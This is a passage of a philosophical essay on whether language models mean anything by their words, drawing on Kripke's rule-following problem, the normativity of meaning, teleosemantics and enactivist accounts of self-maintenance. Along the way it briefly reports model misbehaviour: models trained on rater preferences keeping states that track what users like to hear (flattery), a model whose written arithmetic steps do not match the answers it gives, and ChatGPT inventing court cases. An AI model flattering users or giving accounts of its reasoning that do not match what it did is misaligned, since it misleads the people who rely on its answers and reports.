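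Kripke's argument doesn't by itself show that people have meaning of their own and machines only borrow it. Jones, unlike a calculator, can say that she is multiplying, but the sceptic will ask what makes her word "multiplying" stand for multiplication and not nultiplication. An engineer's intention to build a multiplier is a mental state, so it faces the same question. If nothing makes it about multiplication, it can't make her machine a multiplier. To show that people differ from machines in this way, one has to find something in people that answers the sceptic and is missing from machines.

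Ramos-Díaz thinks that physical facts can never exclude every rival rule, yet people plainly follow definite rules in logic and mathematics, so their ability to do so must go beyond the physical. But it isn't clear how this would help, because a non-physical state could stand for quus just as well as plus unless something about that state excluded quus. Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a basic state that nothing else explains. He called this desperate, because it leaves the state's nature completely mysterious and doesn't explain how any finite state could rule out a quus-like reading.

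Boghossian and Colin McGinn reply that Kripke never showed what is wrong with facts about meaning that can't be explained in other terms. They may be right, but someone who accepts such facts about people still needs a reason to deny that there are any about machines. Having a brain is not an obvious reason if brains are as open to conflicting interpretations as circuits are.

### Adding beyond the training range

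Some language models behave as though they meant quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained the model Lucie-7B to add numbers of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6 percent of these sums right, but only 13.6 percent when the numbers were one or two digits longer and 2.3 percent when they were three or four digits longer. Explicit markers for each digit's position and similar aids helped other models add longer numbers, but their accuracy still fell sharply.

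In another experiment, ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, had to write a formula for one school word problem and reuse it on a second. The researchers prepared 214 such pairs. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula for her income is (a − b − c) × d. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. Putting these numbers into the formula gives $3,485.

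Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 91.6 percent of the second problems right when it solved them directly and 86.9 percent when it applied its own formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2 percent right directly but only 72 percent with its formula. When the researchers changed the problems so that the largest number in each had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its formula fell to 43.5 percent.

Much of that drop seems to come from the arithmetic. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the same labelled quantities and asked for the answer without the formula, it did hardly any better, at 45.3 percent. They also switched off its step-by-step reasoning mode, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

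A third experiment tested more directly whether a model follows a rule it has been given. The rule was the school method for addition. The model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the new digit at the front of the answer so far, remove the last digits, and repeat. It had to write down every intermediate state and then the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90.

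For 55900 + 40560, for example, it wrote 0 for every digit of the running answer and added a step after the procedure should have ended. Its last recorded state would have given 100000, but it answered 96460, which is correct. Across all the lengths the researchers tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps.

Following a rule means acting as one does because the rule requires it, and Qwen3-32B clearly wasn't following this rule most of the time. It must have got its answers in some other way, perhaps by a method it had learned in training, so it may still have been following a rule. Oddly, the procedure still seems to have helped with long numbers. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 39 percent right with it and 26 percent when asked only for the sum.

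Barman and colleagues argue that success on a limited set of tests never establishes that a model has learned a general rule. Kripke's sceptic would agree, since even if a model added perfectly up to a million digits, its answers would still fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for longer numbers. But Barman and colleagues also write that the plus/quus problem predicts a collapse in performance on longer numbers, which is a mistake because the problem isn't about what anyone will answer. Even if Jones answers 125, as everyone expected, the sceptic can still ask whether he meant plus or quus.

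A model's errors don't resolve Kripke's problem either. Most people would make a mistake if they had to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, but we would still say that they meant plus. We could say the same of Lucie-7B when it gets a 33-digit sum wrong, or we could say that it correctly computed some function that differs from addition above 30 digits. The researchers reasonably count its answers as wrong because they built the test to measure addition, but that standard is theirs rather than the model's.

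Giving a model the rule in words also can't settle what the model means, because it still has to apply words such as "last digit" and "carry". People have the same difficulty. Boghossian describes following a rule as accepting it and then inferring what it requires in a given case. But inference itself involves following rules, so applying any rule would first require applying another. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. John McDowell thinks the mistake is to suppose that we must interpret a rule before applying it, when a trained person simply applies it.

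On either view, people at some point respond as they were trained to, without consulting anything. So a chatbot is not disqualified merely because it prints "Madrid" without consulting a rule about capitals. Kripke's own solution was to look at how a community corrects its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test encounters only a fixed record of such corrections.

### From "correct" to "ought"

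Kripke also objected to dispositional accounts of meaning because dispositions concern what Jones will answer, whereas he thought that what she means by "plus" determines what she should answer. He called the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive". If he is right, anything that means something by a word must be subject to an "ought".

Suppose that someone has answered the sceptic, and that "capital" means capital for the chatbot because of some fact about the chatbot itself. The argument that it then ought to use the word in a certain way has three steps:

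1. "e" means F.
2. Therefore, applying "e" to x is correct only if x is F.
3. Therefore, one ought to apply "e" to x only if x is F.

To apply a word is to use it to say something about a thing, as with "capital" in "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". Asking whether Barcelona is the capital doesn't count as applying the word. Almost everyone accepts that step 2 follows from step 1, because a word that was correct of everything would mean nothing. People disagree about whether step 3 follows from step 2.

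Boghossian argued in 1989 that if an expression means something, that fact implies "a whole set of normative truths about my behavior with that expression". Daniel Whiting has since defended this view on the ground that "correct" is a normative word. He argues that calling a use of a word incorrect already implies that something is wrong with it.

The obligation is hard to state. If one ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green, then everyone is obliged to call every green thing "green", which nobody could do. Step 3 avoids this by saying "only if". But Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out that, read literally, this may be too weak. It implies that one has no obligation to call a red thing "green", but one could still be allowed to. Whiting's later version uses "may": one may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. This rules out calling a red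 thing "green" without requiring anyone to call every green thing "green".

Lies are another difficulty, since a spy may have excellent reasons to say that the Spanish government sits in Barcelona. Whiting replies that the obligation holds only other things being equal, so stronger reasons can override it, as an emergency can override a promise. Hattiangadi answers that a real obligation, even a weak one, doesn't disappear just because nobody cares about it, yet she sees no obligation left when neither speaker nor audience cares whether the statement is true. Whiting insists that the speaker has still done something wrong, though nothing serious.

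Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the move from step 2 to step 3. They hold that step 2 uses "correct" in a non-normative sense. On their view, the meaning of "green" sorts uses of the word into true and false ones, much as a lock sorts keys into those that fit and those that don't. Using a key that doesn't fit breaks no rule. Someone who wants to open the door ought to use a key that fits, but that "ought" comes from what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of weather, which affects how people should dress only because of their desires.

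Defenders of the "ought" reply that being correct is different from having the feature that makes something correct. A pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly by playing certain notes, but someone who calls her performance correct is saying more than which notes she played. Glüer and Wikforss can accept this and still ask why a theory of meaning needs the normative notion of correctness, when "true" and "false" already sort the uses of a word in the same way.

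Claudine Verheggen suggests that meaning differs from the weather because it always affects what a person should say if she intends to say something meaningful, whatever else she wants. But what she should say still depends on her wishes. If she wants to mislead someone about Spain's capital, she should use a sentence that is false given what "capital" means.

The critics seem to have the better of this exchange. Smith's case shows that a theory of meaning must leave room for mistakes, but all this requires is a standard by which 28 is the wrong answer to 19 + 19. It doesn't require an obligation to meet the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists a 2005 paper by Boghossian himself among the criticisms of the view that meaning is normative. (The contents of thoughts may be a different matter. In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian considers how one might get from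 the content of a thought to an "ought", and prefers to go through correctness, where Allan Gibbard goes through rules.)

People who call Barcelona the capital of Spain may still break a rule about assertion. Timothy Williamson has proposed that one must assert only what one knows. But someone can use a word with its full meaning in a joke or a guess without asserting anything. Whether the chatbot breaks such a rule by saying "Barcelona" depends on whether it makes assertions, and the meaning of "capital" doesn't settle that.

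### Ginsborg's middle course

Hannah Ginsborg agrees with Kripke that dispositions aren't enough for meaning, but she thinks the missing element is simpler than a rule. On her view, people mean something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take each use to be appropriate as they make it. They can take a use to be appropriate without having in mind a rule that makes it correct, and Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

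A small child threading red and blue beads in turn will reach for a red one after a blue one, and will push away another blue one if someone hands it to her. She couldn't state the pattern, but she takes red to be what comes next. Stabler's wire, by contrast, passes on its pulses without taking anything to be appropriate. Ginsborg's account explains this difference without requiring the child to consult a rule, so it avoids Boghossian's regress.

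Ginsborg's account is less convincing as an answer to the sceptic. Jones takes 125 to be appropriate, but she has no such attitude to sums that are too long for her to consider, so her attitudes don't distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those sums. Smith presumably takes 28 to be the appropriate answer to 19 + 19, although the correct answer is 38. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection, that a pattern of uses which someone ought to make can still fit more than one meaning. If Ginsborg relies on dispositions to choose between those meanings, she faces the original problems with dispositions.

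Applied to chatbots, Ginsborg's account raises the question of whether a model takes its answers to be appropriate, as well as being disposed to give them. A model can print "That is correct", but this is just more output, and ChatGPT gave similar assurances about court cases it had made up. Better evidence would be a state inside the model that registered that "Barcelona" doesn't fit the question and led the model to withdraw it. Even then, it would be debatable whether the state amounted to taking the answer to be inappropriate or was more like a spelling checker. Ginsborg offers no way to settle this for a machine, because she regards these basic inclinations as distinctive of human nature.

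### Meaning without obligation

If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, a machine's words could be fully meaningful even if the machine had no obligations. Suppose it was asked for the capital of Spain and answered "Barcelona", meaning capital by "capital" and Spain by "Spain". Its answer would be false given what it meant, but it would not have violated any obligation, and it might not correct the error. Its indifference to truth would therefore not be evidence that its words were meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do argue that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, but because chatbots lack intentions rather than because they lack obligations.

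If Boghossian's 1989 argument was sound, any machine that meant something by its words would be obliged to use them correctly. But that obligation might play no part in what the machine does, just as a local law plays no part in the decisions of a visitor who has never heard of it. On Whiting's view, a chatbot that meant capital by "capital" and kept printing "Barcelona" after reading an accurate atlas ought not to do so. It wouldn't follow that anything in the chatbot counted against printing it again.

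## Norms from functions acquired in training

A heart that beats too weakly to move blood is malfunctioning, although nobody assigned it a function. For Kripke, we can call a device faulty only if we know what it is supposed to do, and a calculator's designers can tell us. With an animal, according to teleological theories of content (teleosemantics for short), we can look at its history of selection. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and kept them alive. Those hearts also thumped, but thumping didn't help anyone survive, so it is a side effect and pumping is the heart's proper function.

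Larry Wright gave an early definition in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

The first condition wrongly denies functions to broken parts. A heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping among its results, so pumping couldn't be its function. The second condition counts too many effects as functions. If a man grabs an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip conducts the current and persists because it does, but nobody thinks conducting current is the function of his grip. Karen Neander's 1991 definition drops the first condition and ties the second to natural selection. On her definition, an organ's proper function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to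 favour the genes for that type of organ. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured glands of its type for doing so.

A heart can fail, but it isn't about anything. A frog's visual system may be. When a fly crosses the frog's view, cells in its retina fire, its tongue shoots out and it eats. If someone flicks a pellet past, the same cells fire and the frog gets a mouthful of metal. Teleosemantic theories differ in detail, but most hold that a state represents some condition C when:

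- the state carries information about C,
- the rest of the system uses the state to guide what it does, and
- selection or learning kept the state in place because carrying that information helped.

The state misrepresents when it occurs without C. A tree's rings meet only the first condition, so they carry information about its age without representing it. A state can meet all three conditions and still be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm is much less harmful than being eaten.

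Ruth Millikan used this approach to answer Kripke in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. His ancestors encountered only some of the possible speeds, so their turns also fit a rule with a quus-like exception for the rest. Millikan replied that the exception does nothing to explain how those ancestors caught females, so it isn't part of the rule that selection favoured. Like David Lewis's appeal to natural properties, her reply assumes that some ways of describing the facts are better than others. Unlike Stabler's wire, though, the hoverfly has a history that gives us a reason to count some of its behaviour as failure.

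### Fly, food or dark speck

Selection may not settle what the frog's state is about. If the small dark things that flew past ancestral frogs were all flies, then detecting flies and detecting small dark flying things would have helped the frogs equally. Whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on which of these its state is about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever trace this objection to Jerry Fodor, and PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes indeterminate functions as the main objection to teleological theories.

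Millikan bases the signal's meaning on the part of the animal that uses it. Striking with the tongue helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means that food is there. The pellet isn't food, so the frog's state is false.

Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes her example of toads, whose visual states have the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. A toad's eye can't detect nutrition, and a scientist explaining how it works would talk about size and motion. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so on Neander's view the toad sees it correctly even though it isn't nutritious. The toad's state would be false if, for example, nerve damage made the cells fire when nothing was there.

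Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it indicates if the animal came to use the state because it indicates that thing. He raised the problem of indeterminacy for this view, using the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them down towards the low-oxygen water they need to survive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, their magnets may have misrepresented where the safe water was, or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought nothing could settle which was right for a creature with only one cue. But if an animal recognises the same thing by many cues and can learn new ones, its state has no fixed list of cues to represent, so the thing itself is the better candidate.

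Nicholas Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival can stabilise an outcome, such as catching food, which then counts as one of the system's tasks. The system's internal states represent the conditions they correlate with when that correlation explains how the system performs the task. Shea also allows a correspondence in structure to provide the explanation, as when the layout of a map explains why its user reaches a destination. For the frog, his account tends to favour food over specks as what the state represents, because catching a speck helped frogs only when it was food.

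### What prediction selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein treat the training of a language model as a kind of artificial selection, in which a pattern of parameters gets its function from its role in lowering prediction error. Training repeatedly adjusts a single network, whereas evolution acts on a population whose members compete and reproduce. But many defenders of teleosemantics already count learning as a source of functions, and Justin Garson has argued that a process can produce functions by retaining some things rather than others because of their effects, even if nothing is copied. That would cover both connections between neurons and the parameters of a model.

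Pre-training retains whatever helps to predict the next token. In 2021, Patrick Butlin concluded that a model trained this way has no functions directed at the world, because the task concerns only relations between words. He has since changed his view, but Grindrod agrees with the earlier one. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would presumably learn to continue the texts very well, although its states would have nothing to be about.

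Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens. Similarly, a heart's proximate function is to pump blood, and by doing so it performs the ultimate function of supplying the body with oxygen. They argue that pre-training can sometimes produce ultimate functions directed at the world, though they argue this more tentatively than they do for preference training. People can report any one fact in a vast number of ways, and a model needs far fewer parameters to represent the fact once and derive the wordings than to memorise each report separately. Training to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training to compress it, so it favours the more compact solution. They think this explains why Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, came to represent the board.

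Grindrod's artificial language shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee functions directed at the world. It doesn't show that prediction never produces them, because his texts, unlike those about Othello, don't describe anything. The Othello case is harder to extend to facts such as the capital of Spain. The legality of a move depends strictly on the board, whereas a state that made a model continue a misinformed web page with "Barcelona" would be doing exactly what pre-training selected it for. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit the claim to some domains, of which games are the clearest example.

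### What preference training adds

Their main argument concerns preference training, and they illustrate it with a simplified case. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one that contains more truth and less falsehood, ignoring everything else. Developers then train the model on these choices by direct preference optimisation, a method that does without the separate scoring model used in RLHF. If the judges preferred "Madrid" to "Barcelona", the optimiser lowers the quantity

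−log σ( β [ log(P(Madrid) / P₀(Madrid)) − log(P(Barcelona) / P₀(Barcelona)) ] ),

where P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the same function as in RLHF, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The quantity falls as "Madrid" gains probability relative to "Barcelona".

Over many such pairs, the optimiser strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states survive because they carry information about the subject of the answers, and so acquire the function of carrying it. Whether a state has performed that function depends on facts about Spain, not just on which words usually follow which. A model can have such states even if it still often makes things up, just as the nervous prey animal can have states about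 predators.

Grindrod finds it odd that so much should depend on preference training, which is a small part of the training process. GPT-3 was already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own "Lucky Pre-Training" example shows the oddity. One model goes through both pre-training and preference training, while another goes through only pre-training and happens to end up with the same parameters. The two models will behave identically, but only the first has the functions that come from preference training.

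One reply to Grindrod draws on biology. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore hold that a part's function depends on recent selection, including selection that only maintains the part. Similarly, a short second stage of training could change the function of a model's machinery for answering questions by preserving what makes answers true, even if pre-training had built nearly all of that machinery and the model already performed impressively.

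It's less clear that preference training gives any particular state a function. The judges may never have seen a question about Spain, and the model may have answered "Madrid" correctly before this training began. In Millikan's chameleon example, selection gave the skin the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so even a pattern no chameleon has had before has the function of matching the leaf beneath it. If preference training selected a general mechanism for recalling facts, then whatever that mechanism produces when someone asks about Spain would likewise have the function of matching the facts about Spain. Whether models have such a general mechanism or many narrower ones is a question for interpretability research.

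### Madrid, approval or tokens

The chatbot's state might be about Madrid, about what raters approve of, or merely about tokens. Tokens are the least plausible candidate, for the reason Dretske gave. A model can reach Madrid from "the capital of Spain", from the same question in Polish or from a description of the Prado museum, and these share hardly any tokens. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Peter Schulte's extension of Neander's account applies a similar idea to vision, according to an abstract by Lance Balthazar on PhilArchive. Schulte emphasises perceptual constancies, such as seeing a wall as the same white at noon and at dusk despite the change in the light reaching the eye. A state that stays the same while the light varies more plausibly represents the wall than the light.

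Approval is a much more serious rival. If a misprinted atlas had convinced every judge that the capital of Spain was Barcelona, preference training would have favoured "Barcelona". Frogs survived when they swallowed food, and training preserves a model's states when raters like the output, so approval seems to play the role for the model that food plays for the frog. Cojocariu presses this point against Coelho Mollo and Millière. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so its selection depends directly on the world, while a model's selection depends only on a rater's judgment about a piece of text. On Cojocariu's view, the model relies on the rater's connection to the world and has none of its own.

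But a system's states needn't be about the reward it gets for being right. A pupil who learns the capitals of Europe only to get gold stars from her teacher still forms beliefs about Europe, and some of them will be false if the teacher is misinformed. The same holds on Shea's account, even if we say that the model's task is to win approval. We would still explain how its states won approval for answers about Spain by their correlation with the facts about Spain, which the judges knew.

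This explanation doesn't apply everywhere. Raters also reward flattery, and a state that helped a model agree with its user did so by correlating with the user's opinions, whether or not they were true. On subjects where raters were mostly wrong, training kept states that correlated with their shared error. So a model probably has some states whose function is to track the world and others whose function is to track what people like to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise limit their argument to areas where training emphasised accuracy. The case for world-tracking functions is stronger where developers reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as running a program it has written, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

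Cojocariu also objects that a model is linked to the world only through its history. A frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, whereas a model's states reflect the texts it learned from. He imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars, where it recommends stepping outside for some fresh air. The settlers' language soon adapts to a place where going outside is lethal, but the model's doesn't until someone trains it on what they write.

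The example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but so can a person. A hermit who has heard no news for twenty years may be wrong about who governs Spain, but his beliefs are still about Spain, which is why they can be wrong. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they would have access to news of a new Spanish capital about as soon as their users did. Cojocariu is right that a frog's survival depends on its states and a model's doesn't. But his argument also needs the premise that a state can't be about the world unless the system has something to lose, and the frog example doesn't establish that premise.

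### A duplicate with no history

Teleosemantic theories make the content of an animal's present thoughts depend on its past, which Godfrey-Smith describes as controversial in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998). The standard example is Swampman, a duplicate of Davidson that Davidson imagined being created by lightning. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories his heart has no function and his thoughts have no content, although he greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. Cappelen and Dever say this sort of verdict is arguably a bad one.

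Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this verdict for machines. They imagine an untrained model that starts, by coincidence, with exactly the parameters of a trained one. This "Swamp LLM" would answer "Madrid" as often as the trained model, but they hold that nothing would make that answer a success and "Barcelona" a failure. This lack of norms needn't be permanent. Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports his view that they can acquire it once Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. A short period of further training would give the Swamp LLM's states content in the same way.

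Defenders can also say that they are describing what representation is, and that our intuitions about freak cases are no better a guide to this than to the chemistry of water. Ordinary copying is not a problem either. When a company copies a trained model onto a thousand computers, each copy has its parameters because of the original's training, so it inherits the original's functions much as a child's heart inherits its function.

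Another response is to make content depend less on history. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if states can be about the world only through causal and informational links, and it considers structural correspondence as another way. The Swamp LLM's vectors for cities would still be arranged somewhat like the cities on a map. But on Shea's account, this correspondence gives the vectors content only if it explains success at some task, so something would still have to make answering questions the Swamp LLM's task.

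### Functions borrowed from designers

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from June 2026, proposes that a system can get its functions from people's purposes, and calls these deployment functions. On this proposal, a chatbot has the function of answering factual questions if people design, deploy or use it to do so, regardless of what its training rewarded. The function of each component is whatever it contributes to answering those questions.

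Hurshman (2024) argued that engineers' intentions can't give a network's components functions, because engineers usually don't know what the components do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming plates. On this view, a chatbot state that should carry information about Spain but doesn't would misrepresent Spain, because it fails to help the chatbot provide the facts people use it for. The Swamp LLM would have states about Spain as soon as someone started using it.

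Deployment functions fit the practice of engineers who want to know why a model is failing its current users. But they make the content derived, because it then depends on how people use the model. If a teacher used the same chatbot to produce tempting wrong answers for quizzes, the function of its components would change, as the function of Dennett's soft-drink machine changed when it was moved to Panama.

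Selection in training also depends on people, but the states it produces may not need people to interpret them. Commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak observes that engineers also tune a heating system's controller until it behaves successfully, and that in both cases a person judges the success. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a dog that sees a sheep doesn't need a shepherd to interpret what it sees. If people bred it partly for noticing sheep, that explains how its states came to be about sheep, and they remain about sheep after the shepherd dies. A model's states could likewise have content of their own even though people chose what to reward. A defender of teleosemantics might even grant the heating controller a little content, if tuning kept some state in it because that state tracked the room's temperature.

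Developers decided to reward chatbots for telling the truth, but they could have rewarded amusing falsehoods instead. So preference training may give a model states that are about Spain without giving it an intrinsic norm of representing Spain accurately.

### Malfunction without an "ought"

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Sheldon Davies doubted that selection creates standards at all. If the theory defines a heart by the capacity that selection favoured, then an organ that can't pump isn't a defective heart, because it isn't a heart. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg, replying to a related charge of circularity, first trace the line of descent through which animals inherit an organ, and only then ask where along that line selection for pumping began and ended. A heart that can't pump is still on that line, so it can still count as a defective heart. We can follow a set of a language model's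 parameters through training in the same way, and it remains the set that training preserved even when it leads to the wrong output "Barcelona".

Another complaint is that "malfunction" sounds like criticism, although the theory only compares what a part does now with what parts of its type did in the past. Neander, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's original entry on these theories, accepts this. She calls the norms of function descriptive and says that defenders of the theories may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without a further premise. For example, if a malaria parasite's parts for entering red blood cells fail, they have malfunctioned, but nobody has a reason to wish they had worked.

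Neander's concession does not undermine teleosemantics as a theory of content, because a state can be inaccurate without violating any "ought", as the dispute over meaning and obligation suggested. But the concession does limit what we can learn from the theory about a chatbot.

How the theory classifies the answer "Barcelona" depends on what happened inside the chatbot. If its states favoured Madrid but random sampling picked Barcelona, the states performed their function and the failure came later, as when a frog sees a fly but misses it with its tongue. If a teacher had asked the chatbot for a wrong answer, there may have been no failure. But if the chatbot was answering a plain question, and a state with the function of tracking Spain's capital linked Spain to Barcelona, then the chatbot misrepresented Spain, and its answer was a malfunction by a standard that doesn't depend on how any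 reader interprets it. If the state's function was only to track what raters approve of, it failed only if they wouldn't have approved of the answer.

Even when the chatbot misrepresents Spain, teleosemantics does not require it to treat the answer as a failure. A frog with a mouthful of pellets will still snap at the next one. During training, the optimiser, not the chatbot, responded to wrong answers by changing the parameters. After training, the state that produced "Barcelona" can keep producing it. The state's training history makes each repetition a malfunction, but it does not make the chatbot answerable for any of them.

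## Norms from self-maintenance

A frog that keeps snapping at metal pellets will starve, but nothing happens to a chatbot that keeps naming Barcelona as the capital of Spain. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why only the frog has standards of its own. A living thing has to keep producing itself under conditions that could destroy it, so on their view events can be good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants from it. The idea is central to enactivism, an approach that explains the mind through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings.

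### Metabolism and self-production

The philosopher Hans Jonas began his argument with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an animal lasts only by exchanging its matter, building food into its body as old material breaks down and leaves. Jonas wrote of organisms that "their activity as such is their being". He concluded that continuing to exist is a goal that belongs to the organism itself, since it must act to keep existing.

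Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, joined this idea to autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana had developed in Chile in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components:

1. continually regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a unit distinct from its surroundings.

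In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that metabolism needs. Weber and Varela argue that such a system affirms its own existence by producing itself, and so has a point of view from which its surroundings matter. Sucrose, for example, is just a molecule until a bacterium makes it food by swimming towards it and living on it.

The step from self-production to self-affirmation is large, because "affirmation" suggests an attitude, and a bacterium may have no attitudes. Maturana didn't take this step and continued to describe living things without attributing purposes to them. *Living systems* compares the two positions. It notes that descriptions of nature usually shouldn't refer to purposes, and examines whether organisms differ enough from the rest of nature to justify an exception.

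### Adaptivity

A starving cell and a well-fed one are equally autopoietic as long as both are still producing themselves. Autopoiesis alone therefore doesn't explain how things can go badly for a cell that is still alive. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that bring it closer to breakdown from those that take it further away, and can counteract the first kind before it breaks down.

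A system is precarious if each of its processes would decay without support from the others, as heart muscle dies without the blood the heart pumps. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, also apply the word to particular states. They call a living system's state precarious if the system will die unless its surroundings change, and viable if it will stay alive as long as they don't.

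### A robot that has to turn back

Suppose a robot loses 2 units of charge a minute and fails if it drops below 10. If it is t minutes from its charger, the lowest charge that will get it there is

10 + 2t.

The robot is in a viable state on its charger and in a precarious state everywhere else. When it is twenty minutes away, it needs 50 units of energy to get back. With 49 it can no longer save itself, though it will keep working normally for another nineteen and a half minutes.

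These facts about the battery don't settle whose standard the robot would fail to meet by turning back too late. A fire brigade might send it into a burning building to search until its battery was flat, in which case turning back at 50 would be a mistake. Running out of charge also does this robot no lasting harm, because someone can carry it to the charger and it will work as before.

Nave (2022) makes a similar point in *Every body's gotta eat* about the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts and needs electricity to run, so if it regulated the grid badly enough, it would eventually lose its own power. But its wires and transistors would stay intact, and it could start again once the power returned, whereas a cell without energy falls apart.

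Suppose the robot's motors and circuits wore out within days, and it used its charge to make new ones, including new parts for its repair machinery. If it went without charge for long, the repair machinery would decay too, and recharging the robot wouldn't restart it. The figure of 50 would then follow from how the robot kept itself in existence. The fire brigade could still sacrifice it, but their orders wouldn't change what it needed to survive, just as a farmer's plans for a cow don't change what the cow needs. It wouldn't matter much that engineers had made the robot's first parts, since a cell also gets its first parts from something else, namely another cell.

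Even this standard might not guide what the robot did. If an engineer had mistakenly set it to turn back at a charge of 45, the robot would do so and stop two and a half minutes short of its charger. Its upkeep would require turning back at 50, but nothing in the robot would register this.

### Norms in a simulated cell

Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to model how a system can both establish a norm and follow it. Their simulated cell contains an amount A of chemicals that make more of themselves from food, F. With their choice of constants, A changes at the rate

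dA/dt = 0.5 F A² − 0.075 A³ − A.

The first term is the growth of A from food, the second is the same reaction in reverse, and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with A above about 1.76 settles at 7.57, while a cell that starts below 1.76 dwindles to nothing. If F stays below about 1.1, every cell dies. The modellers chose the constants, but they didn't set these thresholds separately. The thresholds follow from the way the cell produces itself.

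For each precarious state, they then calculated the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back in time. They define a cell as following the norm when the effect of its movement correlates positively with the increase it needs. They simulated cells that move like the bacterium *E. coli*, swimming straight when food seems to be increasing and otherwise turning at random. One cell survived despite twice moving away from the food. Another was heading towards the food near the end but died because it was too slow.

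These two cases help answer an objection from Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo. In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, they argue that we can't distinguish a cell's own failures from the effects of a hostile environment, so a cell's behaviour may fail to keep it alive but is never incorrect. In the model, however, the surviving cell sometimes moved the wrong way, and the other cell was moving the right way when it died. But the modellers draw this distinction, using calculations that play no part in the cell.

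Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that their cell follows its norm "blindly", because it responds to food and not to the state of its own metabolism. The norm is intrinsic to this kind of cell, but it isn't binding, because the cell doesn't treat anything as a failure to be put right. They suggest making the cell's movement depend on its metabolism as well as on food, and cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria adjust their swimming in this way. Such a cell would respond to its own condition, but this is still far from recognising a mistake.

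The result of the simulation is not good or bad for the computer that runs it either. When A reaches zero, the program works as well as before. A model of self-maintenance can show what norms a real cell would have without having norms itself.

### Functions without a history

The same approach explains function without relying on past selection. On the organizational account, a heart has the function of pumping because pumping now helps maintain the body that maintains the heart. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the usual order of explanation, holding that selection favoured the heart because it already had this function. Even Swampman's heart would therefore have a function, although it has no history.

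Barandiaran distinguishes three ways for a part to go wrong. It can work in the right direction but too slowly or weakly, like a heart that pumps too little blood. It can also work in the wrong direction, like an immune system that attacks healthy tissue, or do nothing.

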